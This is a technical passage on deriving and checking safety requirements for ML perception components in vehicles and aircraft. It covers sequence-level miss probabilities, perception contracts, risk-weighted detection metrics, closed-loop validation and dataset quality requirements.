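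EASA's 2024 concept paper describes the same conversion in the other direction: developers start with a failure probability for the model and analyse how later processing changes it. EASA warns that such error rates are averages, and its procedure includes a step for finding the conditions in which errors are unusually high. Developers who skip that step and apply a six-in-12 rule to average error rates would get the optimistic number in the first row of the table.

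### A requirement on the whole sequence

The team needs a requirement on sequences as well as the one on images, and it can divide the limit between them. Suppose it allows 10⁻⁴ for signs that the model practically never detects and 10⁻⁴ for scattered misses on the others. The model may then be blind to one sign in 10,000. On all other signs, it may miss about 11% of images, which is hardly stricter than the original 12.4%. Nearly all the difficulty is in limiting blind spots, which recall does not measure. The per-image requirement is still worth keeping because developers can check it on any labelled images after every training run and discard weak models early.

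*The missing link* (2021), a template for arguing that a car's perception is safe, separates errors by cause. For each condition that can produce errors, engineers write a bound on the probability of a dangerous sequence in terms of errors in single frames. In the paper's example, a car about to turn left misjudges an oncoming car's position in several frames, and therefore its speed. If rain causes the errors, engineers may treat them as independent and multiply their probabilities. They can't do this if the cause is the oncoming car's reflective surface, because the same error then recurs in every frame.

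Which sequences of misses are dangerous depends on the software that uses the detections. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a tracker forgets a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. The requirement is therefore to avoid 14 misses in a row, whereas for the no-entry signs the order of misses does not matter. A single car of a kind that the detector cannot recognise is enough to cause such a run, even though a given run of 14 would have a probability of only 10⁻¹⁴ if misses were independent and occurred at a rate of 10%.

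Engineers can also state the limit in seconds. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated a car that loses sight of the vehicle ahead on a motorway. When the vehicle disappeared for more than 0.4 seconds, the car collided with it in 27.3% of runs. The controller treated the vehicle as new when it reappeared, and braking started 0.6 seconds late on average. In other car-following simulations, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that raising the detection rate prevented more collisions only up to a rate of about 75%. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps between detections were short enough.

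*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models missed detections as a continuous-time Markov chain, in which the detector switches at random between seeing an object and missing it, and stays in each state for a while. Suppose a detector loses the car ahead for 10% of the time. Under this model, it has about two gaps in detection an hour longer than 0.4 seconds if the gaps average 0.05 seconds, and more than 300 if they average 0.5 seconds. A requirement on such a detector therefore needs to specify both the share of time lost and the average length of a gap. Yan and colleagues use the model to prove that an adaptive cruise control stays stable despite the errors. Stability is a weaker result than a limit on collisions, but the proof does not assume that errors are independent from frame to frame.

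The test must count failures in the same unit as the requirement. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, give a runway detector an illustrative limit of 10⁻⁴ failures per approach. They check it by sampling combinations of distance and glide-slope angle, each describing a single moment of an approach. In an example that they deliberately stopped early, the estimated failure probability was 5.8 × 10⁻³, which is a share of moments, not approaches. The same estimate could mean that every approach contains a failure, if the detector fails briefly at the far end of each, or that 0.58% of approaches do, if it fails throughout on certain runways and never on others. Durand and colleagues suggest switching the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway, which is a good remedy for brief failures at long range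 but does not help with a runway that the detector never recognises.

### False alarms

These calculations for the no-entry signs cover only misses. Pai considers only taxi operations in which a sign is present, assumes that nothing else in the scene resembles one, and acknowledges that these simplifications make the requirements too optimistic.

The omission affects the choice of confirmation rule. If one hit in 12 were enough to confirm a sign, the model could miss the sign in 49% of images and still meet the limit on misses. But if the model also reported a sign in 1% of the images that contain none, the crew would get about 57 false warnings during a ten-minute taxi, which produces 500 sets of 12 images at ten images a second. Under the six-hit rule, they would get one false warning in about two million taxi operations, if the false reports were independent. As with the stop-sign detector,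 the rule would still confirm a billboard that the model misreads in every image. The component therefore needs a limit on false warnings per taxi operation as well as one on missed signs.

### Perception contracts

Engineers can also start from the errors that the control software is able to tolerate. A perception contract lists, for each true state of the world, the outputs that the perception system may give without making the vehicle unsafe. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it with the following parts:

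- x is the true state, such as the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, and e is the environment, such as fog.
- h(x, e) is what the perception system reports.
- g is the controller, which turns a report into steering or braking, and f gives the state that follows.
- R is a set of safe states that the car can always remain in if its controller acts correctly.

The contract M assigns a set of permitted reports, M(x), to each state. It has to meet two conditions:

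Conformance: h(x, e) is in M(x), for every x in R and every environment covered

Correctness: f(x, g(y)) is in R, for every x in R and every report y in M(x)

Conformance and correctness together prove that the car stays safe. If the car starts in R, conformance means that the report is permitted, and correctness means that any permitted report leads to another state in R. The same argument applies at every later step. The proof contains no probabilities, so it requires no assumption about independence. It holds even if the perception system makes the worst permitted error every time.

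For example, a car might need 28 metres to stop from 50 km/h and commit to stopping as soon as its camera reports a pedestrian within 35 metres. At ten images a second, it travels 1.4 metres between images. While the pedestrian is more than 29.4 metres away, any report is safe, because the car will get another image before the last moment to react. Between 28 and 29.4 metres, the reported distance must be 35 metres or less. The contract therefore permits a five-metre overestimate in that range but not a miss. A limit on recall would treat a miss there the same as a miss at 80 metres.

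Real contracts have many more dimensions, and researchers build them partly from data. For a lane-keeping car, *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) divides the possible states into regions and uses linear regression in each to estimate the perception system's typical output. An algorithm then defines the contract as a ball around that typical output, limiting the radius so that every output inside the ball keeps the car in its safe set.

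A contract can also show where the system should not operate. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) constructed contracts for an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through gates in *Refining Perception Contracts*. They used their method to identify the conditions under which the aircraft can land safely, and found that a low sun might make the landing unsafe.

The weak point is conformance, which engineers can test on examples but cannot prove for a large network in all weathers. To show what happens when it fails, Miao and colleagues simulated a car following another vehicle in 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. With perfect perception, all 54 runs were safe. With a real camera-based system, the car crashed or left its lane in all 45 runs in fog and rain, but in no others. They then reversed the contract, so that software in the car could work out which true states might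 have produced each report and act on the most dangerous one. This made 33 of the 45 runs safe and lengthened journeys by only 2.8% on average. In the other 12, the true state was sometimes outside the set that the software considered, so the theorem did not apply. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) includes probability in the definition of a contract, which gives a set that contains the true value with high probability. A controller using this contract landed a quadcopter safely where a controller without it failed. But when conformance is probabilistic, engineers again have to relate errors in single images to failures over a whole sequence.

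They can do this without assuming independence. The probability that at least one of 12 reports breaks the contract is at most 12 times the rate per report, however the breaches are correlated. To guarantee a probability of at most 2 × 10⁻⁴, they would have to limit breaches to one report in 60,000, whereas Pai allows one image in ten. Clustering helps, because 12 breaches on one sign do no more damage than one. A rate of one in 60,000 is unachievable if the contract requires a hit in every image, but it may be achievable where the controller tolerates large errors, like the five metres in the pedestrian example.

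## Choosing metrics that count dangerous errors

Unlike a perception contract, recall counts every missed object equally, so two detectors with the same recall can pose very different risks.

Suppose testers run two detectors on 1,000 marked objects, including 200 parked cars more than 50 metres away and 100 pedestrians within 20 metres. Suppose also that one in 100,000 misses leads to a collision for the parked cars, and one in 100 for the pedestrians.

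| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Distant parked cars missed | 50 | 0 |
| Nearby pedestrians missed | 0 | 50 |
| Recall | 95% | 95% |
| Expected collisions | 0.0005 | 0.5 |

Detector B is 1,000 times as dangerous. Measuring recall separately for cars and pedestrians would reveal the danger here, but it might not if most of the marked pedestrians were far away and detector B missed only the near ones.

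### Weighting errors by their consequences

The simplest way to weight errors is by distance. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, test a version of average precision that weights each object by the inverse of its distance, so a miss at 10 metres counts five times as much as one at 50. This weighting doesn't account for movement. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines criticality as the need to perceive an object in order to avoid a dangerous situation. A vehicle behind the car and driving the opposite way is not critical, even if it is only a few metres away.

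Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, convert each miss into the braking it would demand. For an object moving at constant speed, this is:

required deceleration = (closing speed)² ÷ (2 × (distance − closing speed × reaction time))

With the 0.3-second reaction time that Kaul and colleagues use, a car at 50 km/h would have to brake at 2.1 metres per second squared for a stationary vehicle 50 metres ahead, and at 6.1 for one 20 metres ahead. At 10 metres it would have to brake at 16.5, more than its brakes can deliver. A missed object's score is the hardest braking required while the object goes undetected. For a false alarm, they estimate the total speed the car would lose. One phantom object that lasted 19 seconds would have slowed the car by a total of 26 km/h. On two public datasets, 65% to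 93% of errors fell below the thresholds they chose for a critical error. They recommend the scores for finding and ranking failures, not as a substitute for closed-loop testing.

An object that the detector finds can still be dangerous if the detector puts it in the wrong place. A box two metres too far away gives the car less time to brake than one two metres too near, although both have the same intersection over union. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, score how much of the object the box covers as seen from the car, and whether the near side of the box is at least as close as the real one. (Their printed formula for distance takes a maximum where their description requires a minimum, so anyone implementing it should follow the description.)

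Planner-based metrics weight perception errors by their effect on the driving software's plans. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020), a planner receives first the true objects and then the detector's version of them. The metric, PKL, measures how far the two resulting probability distributions over future routes differ. A missed object that leaves the route unchanged does not affect the score, much as Oboril and colleagues count only errors that change the planner's decision. In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020) rescored every entry in a public detection challenge with PKL. It correlated only somewhat with mean average precision, and the two metrics responded differently to dense traffic, speed, bends and intersections.

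Other metrics combine several factors. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) merges speed, orientation, distance, size and potential damage into one score, and *EPSM* adds errors in lane detection. Such scores are convenient for comparing detectors, but they have no unit that engineers could trace to a tolerable number of collisions, so any target for them is partly arbitrary.

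### From interrupted braking to a miss rate

*The missing link* derives a metric that engineers can trace to a crash rate. Its case study is a car that uses a lidar detector in a small city, at up to 40 km/h and ten frames a second. One branch of the argument runs as follows:

1. The hazardous behaviour is an interruption in braking while the car approaches a stopped vehicle.
2. Physical analysis and simulation show that the shortest interruption that causes a crash lasts 0.48 seconds, or five frames.
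3. The tracker first needs nine consecutive misses to forget the vehicle, as in the earlier example, which makes at least 14 in total.
4. The approach lasts at most 55 frames. The dangerous pattern is therefore 14 or more misses in 55 frames. The argument counts them in any order, which is cautious, because scattered misses would not make the tracker forget.
5. The metric is the share of frames with a vehicle ahead in which the detector misses that vehicle. Misses of other objects do not count.

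(The paper's formula for the metric counts the frames without such a miss, but its results are clearly miss rates.)

The team expected more misses in crowded scenes (more than ten objects within 40 metres) and measured those scenes separately. The last row of the table assumes that misses are independent.

| | Uncrowded | Crowded |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
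| Upper bound at 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of 14 or more misses, from the upper bound | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |

Crowded scenes make up at most 4.3% of the total, so the combined probability of a crash is about 10⁻⁴ per approach. The study assumes one approach every 500 metres. At 40 km/h that is 80 an hour, which gives a crash about every 125 hours.

No acceptance criterion would allow that rate. It is meant as an upper bound, but it could still be too low because, as the paper acknowledges, misses of an unusual car are not independent. If one in 1,000 stopped vehicles were impossible for the detector to recognise, the crash rate would be at least ten times higher. The derivation is still the best example here for a team that needs a target, because a reviewer can challenge each number separately.

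### Training a detector on risk

In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) use the consequences of errors both to train a detector and to judge it. Their system uses a camera to detect other aircraft and makes its own aircraft climb or descend to avoid them. Their baseline is a YOLOv5 detector trained on 10,000 simulated images, with the other aircraft placed at random in the field of view.

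They first calculate ρ(s, ε), the risk of making error ε in situation s. This is the future cost to expect from the controller's response, and the cost is higher the closer the aircraft pass. They then use it in two ways:

training loss = usual loss + λ × ρ(s, ε)

weight of situation s = highest risk from any error − risk with no error

The constant λ sets the influence of risk on the loss. The weight determines how many training images of each situation to generate. It is highest when there is just enough time to avoid a collision. If a collision is unavoidable, detecting the other aircraft makes no difference, so the weight is low, whereas a weight based on distance alone would be near its maximum.

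Corso and colleagues trained three detectors per design and tested each design in 1,000 simulated encounters. Without evasive action, every encounter would end in a near mid-air collision, which they define as aircraft passing within 50 metres vertically and 100 metres horizontally.

| Training | Fewer near collisions than baseline | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 38% |
| Risk term in the loss | Slightly | 37% |
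| More images of high-risk situations | 33% | 39% |
| Both | 37% | 39% |

Most of the improvement came from the choice of images, not the risk term. Recall, which Corso and colleagues measured with the other aircraft at random positions, hardly changed, so this is a real case of detectors with nearly equal recall and different risk. Precision stayed at about 78%, so the new detectors were not simply reporting more aircraft. The 37% applies to aircraft flying straight in a simulator, with the same controller that they used to calculate the risk.

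### Do scores on recorded data predict driving?

All these weights rest on the assumption that a better score means fewer accidents. Most scores come from open-loop tests, which use recorded data, so the car's decisions can't change what happens next. In closed-loop tests, usually run in a simulator, the car's decisions affect what it encounters.

Schreier and colleagues put 16 detectors into the same driving software and tested each one on 36 simulated routes. Liao and colleagues report a similar comparison from their earlier work. The table shows how strongly each metric correlated with collisions, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The nuScenes Detection Score gives half its weight to average precision and half to errors in properties such as position, size and speed.

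| Metric | Schreier and colleagues | Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.903 | 0.699 |
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.907 | 0.806 |
| Average precision weighted by distance | 0.955 | – |
| nuScenes score combined with coverage as seen from the car | – | 0.925 |
| Average change in the planner's route | 0.770 | – |

In both studies the metric designed around the car's viewpoint did best, but the evidence is weak. With 16 detectors, a measured correlation of 0.903 is compatible with a true value from about 0.74 to 0.97. The detectors also came from only eight designs, each saved halfway through training and at the end. The planner-based metric did worst even though the same planner drove the car, perhaps because the metric also penalises harmless changes of route. Scoring a detector on recorded data took about four minutes, compared with three days for the driving test,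 so even an imperfect metric is useful for early comparisons.

For end-to-end systems, testers score the planned route instead of detections. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published open-loop results with scores from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. The traditional open-loop metric is the distance between the planned route and the one a human driver took. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between this distance and the driving score across seven systems, but recalculating it from the seven pairs of numbers in the paper gives −0.14. Neither correlation differs reliably from zero.

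NAVSIM, a newer benchmark on recorded data, checks whether the planned route would lead to a collision, leave the road or make too little progress. Its overall score had a correlation of 0.90 with the driving score across eight systems. The correlation was only 0.45 for the collision component alone and 0.83 for the progress component.

This doesn't show that the collision component fails to predict collisions. The driving score also rewards completing the route, and all eight systems had collision scores between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100, so there was little difference to rank them by. SafeDrive had the best collision score but came fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, but they also say that the protocol behind these scores reports slow driving separately. A safety team would learn more by comparing the collision scores with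 actual collisions.

Newer tests narrow the gap. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that the first version of NAVSIM lets the system plan only once, while the second version adds a stage with synthetic images that depend on what the car did in the first stage. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that such two-stage scores correlated strongly with closed-loop results, particularly for learned planners. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* still classes NAVSIM-style scores as proxy evidence and recommends pairing a test on real recordings with a closed-loop test where other road users react.

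### Robustness to changes that people tolerate

A detector must also work on worse images of the same scene, and engineers have to decide how much worse the images can be. Hawkins required the stop-sign detector to match a competent human in fog but gave no measurement of human performance. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) measured it for the simpler task of deciding whether an image contains a car.

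They showed images to about 2,000 people for 200 milliseconds each, after altering some of them with one of eight changes, such as frost, blur or brightness. They placed all the changes on one scale, from 0 (invisible, or an improvement) to 1, and found the point at which people's answers became significantly worse. For accuracy, this was 0.84 for frost and 0.48 for colour jitter. Up to such a point, they set two kinds of requirement:

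- Correctness-preservation: the model must be at least as accurate on altered images as on the originals.
- Prediction-preservation: the model must keep its original answer as often as it does after a barely visible change. This check needs no labels.

None of the 13 models tested satisfied the requirements with 95% confidence. Some failures were serious, such as one model's accuracy falling from 99.4% to 91.3% under changes of contrast. Other failures provide little information. For example, ResNet50's accuracy fell by 0.45 percentage points under Gaussian noise, but the uncertainty was so large that a model with no loss of accuracy would also have failed.

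Both requirements are relative, so a model that recognises half the cars in clear images and half in frosted ones meets the first. They also give every image the same weight. For a safety goal, the team should measure dangerous misses on the altered images and keep the original target. The team would need new trials with people, because Hu and colleagues tested only classification and the thresholds depend on the images. For example, the frost threshold was 0.61 in a dataset with much lower resolution.

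### An error bound for battery charge

Skoglund and colleagues studied an estimator that reports an electric car's battery charge as a percentage. Nearly every estimate is slightly wrong, so a detection rate would be meaningless. The size and direction of the error matter instead. If the estimate is too low, the charger may continue past full charge, and the battery can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment.

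Skoglund and colleagues set no numerical bound, but engineers could derive one from the battery. Suppose the cells are safe up to 105% of their rated charge, and the charger stops when the estimate reaches 100%. Near full charge, the requirement is then:

true charge − estimated charge ≤ 5 percentage points

An average error cannot replace this bound. If 999 of 1,000 estimates are off by half a point and one is 20 points too low, the root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) is only 0.8 points.

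To test robustness, Skoglund and colleagues fixed single bits in the voltage, current and temperature readings and compared the new estimates with the original ones. Voltage faults caused the largest errors. One voltage fault had a significant effect only below about 44% charge, so an average over the whole cycle would be a poor measure of the error when the battery is nearly full. They measured root mean squared error and absolute deviation, which discard the sign of the error and so cannot distinguish dangerous underestimates from overestimates. Their data also came from discharging, whereas the worst hazard arises during charging.

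Perception needs error bounds too, for example on the distance to a pedestrian. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) proposes specifying perception by a detection range and by bounds on uncertainty and timing, all of which depend on the driving situation.

### Changing planners and scarce cases

Weighted metrics can go out of date when the rest of the car changes. In the stopped-vehicle example, the tracker compensates for nine of the 14 misses needed for a crash. If a new tracker dropped a vehicle after four misses, nine would be enough for a crash. With the same detector, the calculated probability for uncrowded scenes would rise from one in 87,000 approaches to about one in 100. A planner-based metric can also inherit the planner's faults. If the planner didn't react to cyclists, the metric would treat missed cyclists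 as harmless. Schreier and colleagues tested only one planner and warn that others might rely on different cues.

Some of this dependence is desirable, because the new tracker really would make the car more dangerous. The team can store every error with its distance, speed and duration, then recalculate the metric after each change. Kaul and colleagues' metrics avoid using the planner, but only by assuming simplified motion.

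The shortage of relevant cases is harder to fix. The detector's measured miss rate was lower in the 67 crowded frames than elsewhere, but the wide uncertainty on those frames accounts for 89% of the final crash estimate. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same miss rate, the estimate would fall to about a ninth of its current value. Adding easy cases would not help, because detecting a thousand parked cars correctly does not measure how well the detector finds the vehicle ahead. The team has to collect the relevant cases deliberately, on a test track or in simulation, and then weight the results by how often each case occurs on the road. Graded scores such as required braking also help, because they use moderate errors that a strict count would discard.

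### A procedure for choosing the metrics

For the car that needs 28 metres to stop for a pedestrian, a team could choose its metrics in this order:

1. Write down the dangerous error and its conditions. Here, the detector fails to report a pedestrian in the car's path before the distance falls to 28 metres.
2. Choose a unit that matches the safety target, such as misses per encounter. For an estimated quantity such as distance, use a bound on the error in the dangerous direction.
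3. Add a metric for the opposite error, such as needless braking per hour, and measure both at the confidence threshold the car will use.
4. Measure the dangerous error again on images with changes that people tolerate, with the same target.
5. Count the relevant encounters in the available data. If there are too few to support the target, plan to collect more before training begins.
6. Drive several versions of the detector in closed loop with the current planner, and replace any metric that does not track collisions. Repeat this when the planner or tracker changes.
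7. Keep recall and average precision for everyday comparisons between models, but do not use them to approve a release.

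## Deriving and checking data requirements

Testers measure all of these metrics on labelled images, so the images have to suit the target. Developers divide the images into three sets. They train the model on the training set and compare versions of it on the development set. Testers use the test set for the final measurement.

A data requirement is a checkable demand on these sets that traces to a requirement on the AI system. The table shows five kinds for a detector that must report pedestrians in the car's path by day and by night.

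| Property | Metric | Way to set the target | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Share of images from the operational design domain and an equivalent camera | All test images; the team justifies any exceptions in training | An old dataset contains no e-scooters |
| Completeness | Number of different pedestrians in each combination of conditions | Enough to measure the miss rate allowed in that combination | No night images, although the car will drive at night |
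| Balance | Share of each group of pedestrians | In training, enough of each group to bring its miss rate within the limit; in testing, any known shares | Very few wheelchair users |
| Label accuracy | Share of labels that an independent check finds wrong | A small fraction of the miss rate to be measured | Labellers skip half-hidden people |
| Independence | Share of test images from a drive or place that is also in the training set | Zero | Neighbouring video frames end up in both sets |

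A dataset can become less relevant even if it doesn't change. Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Big Data to Fast Data* that ISO/PAS 8800 covers both ageing, as new kinds of vehicle appear on the road, and reuse, when the old images were taken with a different sensor or calibration.

### The dataset lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO divides the dataset lifecycle into requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team works through these phases. The team derives dataset requirements from the AI safety requirements and the operational design domain, then adds more by going through a list of properties such as independence and traceability.

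During design, the team decides which images to collect, simulate or alter, and which metadata to record. For example, the team can't count the pedestrians in night-time images unless each image's time of day is recorded. Implementation covers collection and labelling. Verification checks the dataset against its written requirements, and validation checks that it suits its intended use. Maintenance keeps it up to date after release.

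A dataset safety analysis accompanies the first three phases. One method applies guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to the data. With "no", for example, an analyst might ask what happens if the data contain no pedestrians at night. Another method works backwards from a hazard to its causes. For example, a car might hit someone at dusk because its detector's training data included few people at dusk, because the collection crews drove only in office hours. The remedy is a new data requirement, perhaps that a quarter of all collection hours fall after sunset.

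Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues give sample requirements with pass/fail tests. One requires at least 10,000 images, all annotated, so a set of 11,000 with 9,500 annotated fails. This is easy to check, but 10,000 annotated images of an empty motorway would pass. Another allows only pedestrians who are at most 70% hidden. If the team applies this limit to the test set, the results don't cover a child who is 80% hidden behind a parked car. The safety requirement then needs the same limit, and another part of the system has to deal with the child.

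### The measures in ISO/IEC 5259-2

ISO/IEC 5259-2, published in November 2024, is the general standard for measuring data quality in machine learning. Most of its measures divide the number of items that meet a condition by the number of items the condition applies to. Label completeness for the failed dataset above would be 9,500 ÷ 11,000, or 86%. The standard does not specify whether 86% is good enough. In the standard's final draft, a data quality requirement combines a property of the data with acceptance criteria that depend on how the organisation will use the data.

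It also doesn't specify how to carry out many of the measurements. In *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*, Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026) sorted the measures by what a computer needs to calculate them. Label completeness and all six measures of balance need only the dataset. Semantic accuracy, which is whether a value is true, also needs clean reference data. They say that assessing representativeness requires expert judgement and cannot be automated.

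In one of their experiments, they replaced half the values in each text column of a table of hospital records with other values from the same column. Syntactic accuracy, which measures whether a value is of a permitted kind, fell by only 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. Semantic accuracy, as judged by a language model, fell by 0.57. Similarly, labelling a lamp post "pedestrian" uses a permitted label but is wrong. A dataset can do well on all the measures that are easy to automate and still have wrong labels or the wrong mix of scenes.

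### Counting combinations of conditions

Hawkins's six conditions for stop-sign images form 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations, because three conditions have four levels each and the other three have three. If the team wants 30 different signs for each combination, it needs 51,840 images of stop signs, about as many as the entire German benchmark contains across all its classes of sign. Thirty is just enough to show a recall above 90% for a combination if the detector finds every sign. Collecting the images is also harder than the total suggests, because some combinations may be rare. If a combination applies to one in 100,000 of the signs that a car passes, collecting 30 examples by ordinary driving means passing about three million signs.

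Pairwise coverage needs fewer images because it requires only that every pair of levels, such as heavy rain and strong glare, occurs together in at least one test. There are 183 such pairs here, and each image covers 15 of them. The team needs at least 16 combinations, because rain and fog alone form 16 pairs, and a standard construction covers all 183 pairs with 25 combinations. With 30 images of each, that makes 750 images instead of 51,840. The reduction grows with the number of conditions. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) gives the example of ten yes-or-no conditions, which have 1,024 combinations but need only six tests. It also deals with forbidden pairs, which in the stop-sign case might include strong glare in thick fog.

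Such a test can miss failures that occur only when three conditions combine. Rain, fog and glare have 64 three-way combinations, and 25 tests cover at most 25 of them. The team should add any missing combinations that its safety analysis identifies as dangerous.

Coverage can also be high when the data lack a condition that nobody listed. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) measured pairwise coverage for a model that marks the railway track in images. The images covered 712 of 714 pairs of labels, but fog was not among the labels. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog, the model's mean intersection over union, measured on pixels instead of boxes, fell from 57.7% to 43.9%. They also point out that a pair counts as covered even if only one image contains it. *M³-Test* (2026), which concerns models that answer questions about images, therefore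 judges a set of tests by the failures it exposes as well as by its coverage.

In aviation, EASA expects developers to assess both representativeness and completeness. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) does this for simulated near-collisions between aircraft. It checks representativeness first, on the grounds that adding data to correct the distribution would invalidate an earlier check of completeness. This order seems wrong if completeness means having a minimum number of examples of each combination, because extra data cannot remove existing combinations. Adding data to fill in missing combinations does change the distribution, but the team can correct for this by reweighting the results.

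### Wrong labels and a recall near 98%

Suppose labellers have marked 1,000 objects as pedestrians in the test images, but 20 of them (2%) are actually statues and lamp posts. The detector finds 980 of the 1,000 marked objects, for a measured recall of 98%.

If the detector ignored all 20, it missed no real pedestrians, and its true recall on the marked pedestrians is 100%. If it reported a pedestrian at all 20, perhaps because the same labellers marked its training images, it missed 20 of the 980 real ones, and its recall is just under 98%. Labellers also overlook people. If the images contain another 20 pedestrians whom nobody marked, and the detector missed them too, it found only 960 of 1,000. With a measured miss rate of 2%, the true rate could therefore be anywhere between 0% and 4%.

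A team with these labels cannot tell whether the detector's miss rate is below 1% or above 3%. If both kinds of label error were a tenth as common, at 0.2%, the range would shrink to between 1.8% and 2.2%. This suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the target for the share of wrong labels should be at most a tenth of the miss rate the team has to measure.

Checking the detector's 20 apparent misses by hand takes minutes, but it can only improve the score. It doesn't find people whom both the detector and the labellers overlooked. To find them, someone who has seen neither set of boxes should relabel a random sample, preferably also using lidar data.

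### Why a balanced test set gives the wrong failure rate

A balanced dataset, which has similar numbers of each class, often helps a model learn rare groups such as wheelchair users. Copying the same few images is a poor way to achieve balance, and Reis and colleagues warn that it can make performance worse. Balancing a test set distorts the average. The table shows invented results for 3,000 pedestrians.

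| Group | Number in test set | Missed | Miss rate | Share of pedestrians on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults on foot | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 90% |
| Children | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 9.5% |
| Wheelchair users | 1,000 | 120 | 12% | 0.5% |

The detector misses 150 of 3,000, or 5%. To estimate the miss rate in use, the team has to weight each group by its share on the road:

0.90 × 1% + 0.095 × 2% + 0.005 × 12% = 1.15%

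The balanced average is more than four times too high, but it can also be too low. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians at dawn, by day and at dusk, but 9% at night. A test set with equal numbers of pedestrians from each period gives a miss rate of 3%, but in a taxi that meets 70% of its pedestrians at night, the detector would miss 6.6%.

Balanced data still has an advantage in testing. Among 3,000 pedestrians chosen at random from the road, only about 15 would use a wheelchair, too few to measure their miss rate. The team can collect equal numbers from each group, report each group's results separately, and weight them by the group's share of pedestrians on the road to get the overall rate. It should also set a limit for each group, since an average miss rate of 1.15% would hide that the detector misses one wheelchair user in eight.

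Reweighting requires an accurate share for each group, and the images in each group must resemble those on the road. If all the wheelchair images come from sunny days, reweighting the group will not correct that. The shares should not come from the detector's counts, because a group it never recognises would get a weight of zero.

*The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine* (2024) lists class balance under representativeness, but the two conflict when a disease is rare. A test set with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients is balanced but does not represent the patients in a screening clinic.

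### Keeping the test set independent

If a team assigns 20% of a video's frames to the test set at random and the rest to training, 96% of the test frames will have an immediate neighbour in the training set. This inflates the detector's test score, because it has already seen many of the same pedestrians in nearly identical frames. Separate drives can also overlap if they use the same streets. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues report that two public driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, revisit places across their training and test sets. When researchers separated the sets by location, the performance of models that build maps from sensor data dropped significantly.

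The team should therefore assign each drive and each place to a single set before training starts. A search for near-duplicates can then catch mistakes. The same paper describes a method that gives each image a short code, called a perceptual hash, so that similar images get similar codes. The team also has to restrict how often developers see test results, because they could otherwise adjust the model to the test set without training on it.

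### Labels and synthetic images for a driverless train

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for turning general worries about AI into requirements that a team can check. The team starts with a list of known concerns, such as inaccurate labels, breaks each concern into goals, writes requirements for each goal, and chooses metrics and mitigations to meet them. The paper applies the method to one component of a driverless regional train, a model that identifies which pixels of a camera image show the track.

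| Concern | Goal | Verifiable requirement | Metric or mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate labels | A sound labelling process | Labelling follows quality guidelines, and labellers pass a test on them | Written guidelines and a knowledge test |
| Inaccurate labels | Known accuracy and effect | A person reviews more than x% of labels | Inspection of a sample |
| Inaccurate labels | Known accuracy and effect | Training on inaccurate labels changes the score by no more than a set amount | Two copies of the model, one trained on deliberately altered labels |
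| Inaccurate labels | Automatic detection | The team corrects or removes images whose label score is below a threshold | Confident learning, which uses a model to estimate which labels are wrong |
| Synthetic data | Similar performance | Scores on real and synthetic images differ by no more than a set amount | Mean intersection over union on both |
| Synthetic data | Similar perception | The network's internal activity differs by no more than a set amount | Distance between the two distributions of neuron activity |

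The guidelines have to define what counts as track, because one labeller might mark only the metal rails and another the whole track bed. Schnitzer and colleagues consider systematic errors like this more dangerous in training than random ones, which neural networks tolerate fairly well.

The method makes it easy to see which concerns still lack evidence, and each requirement is either met or not met. But Schnitzer and colleagues rely on a team of experts to set every threshold, and acknowledge that addressing the concerns does not give a probability of harm.

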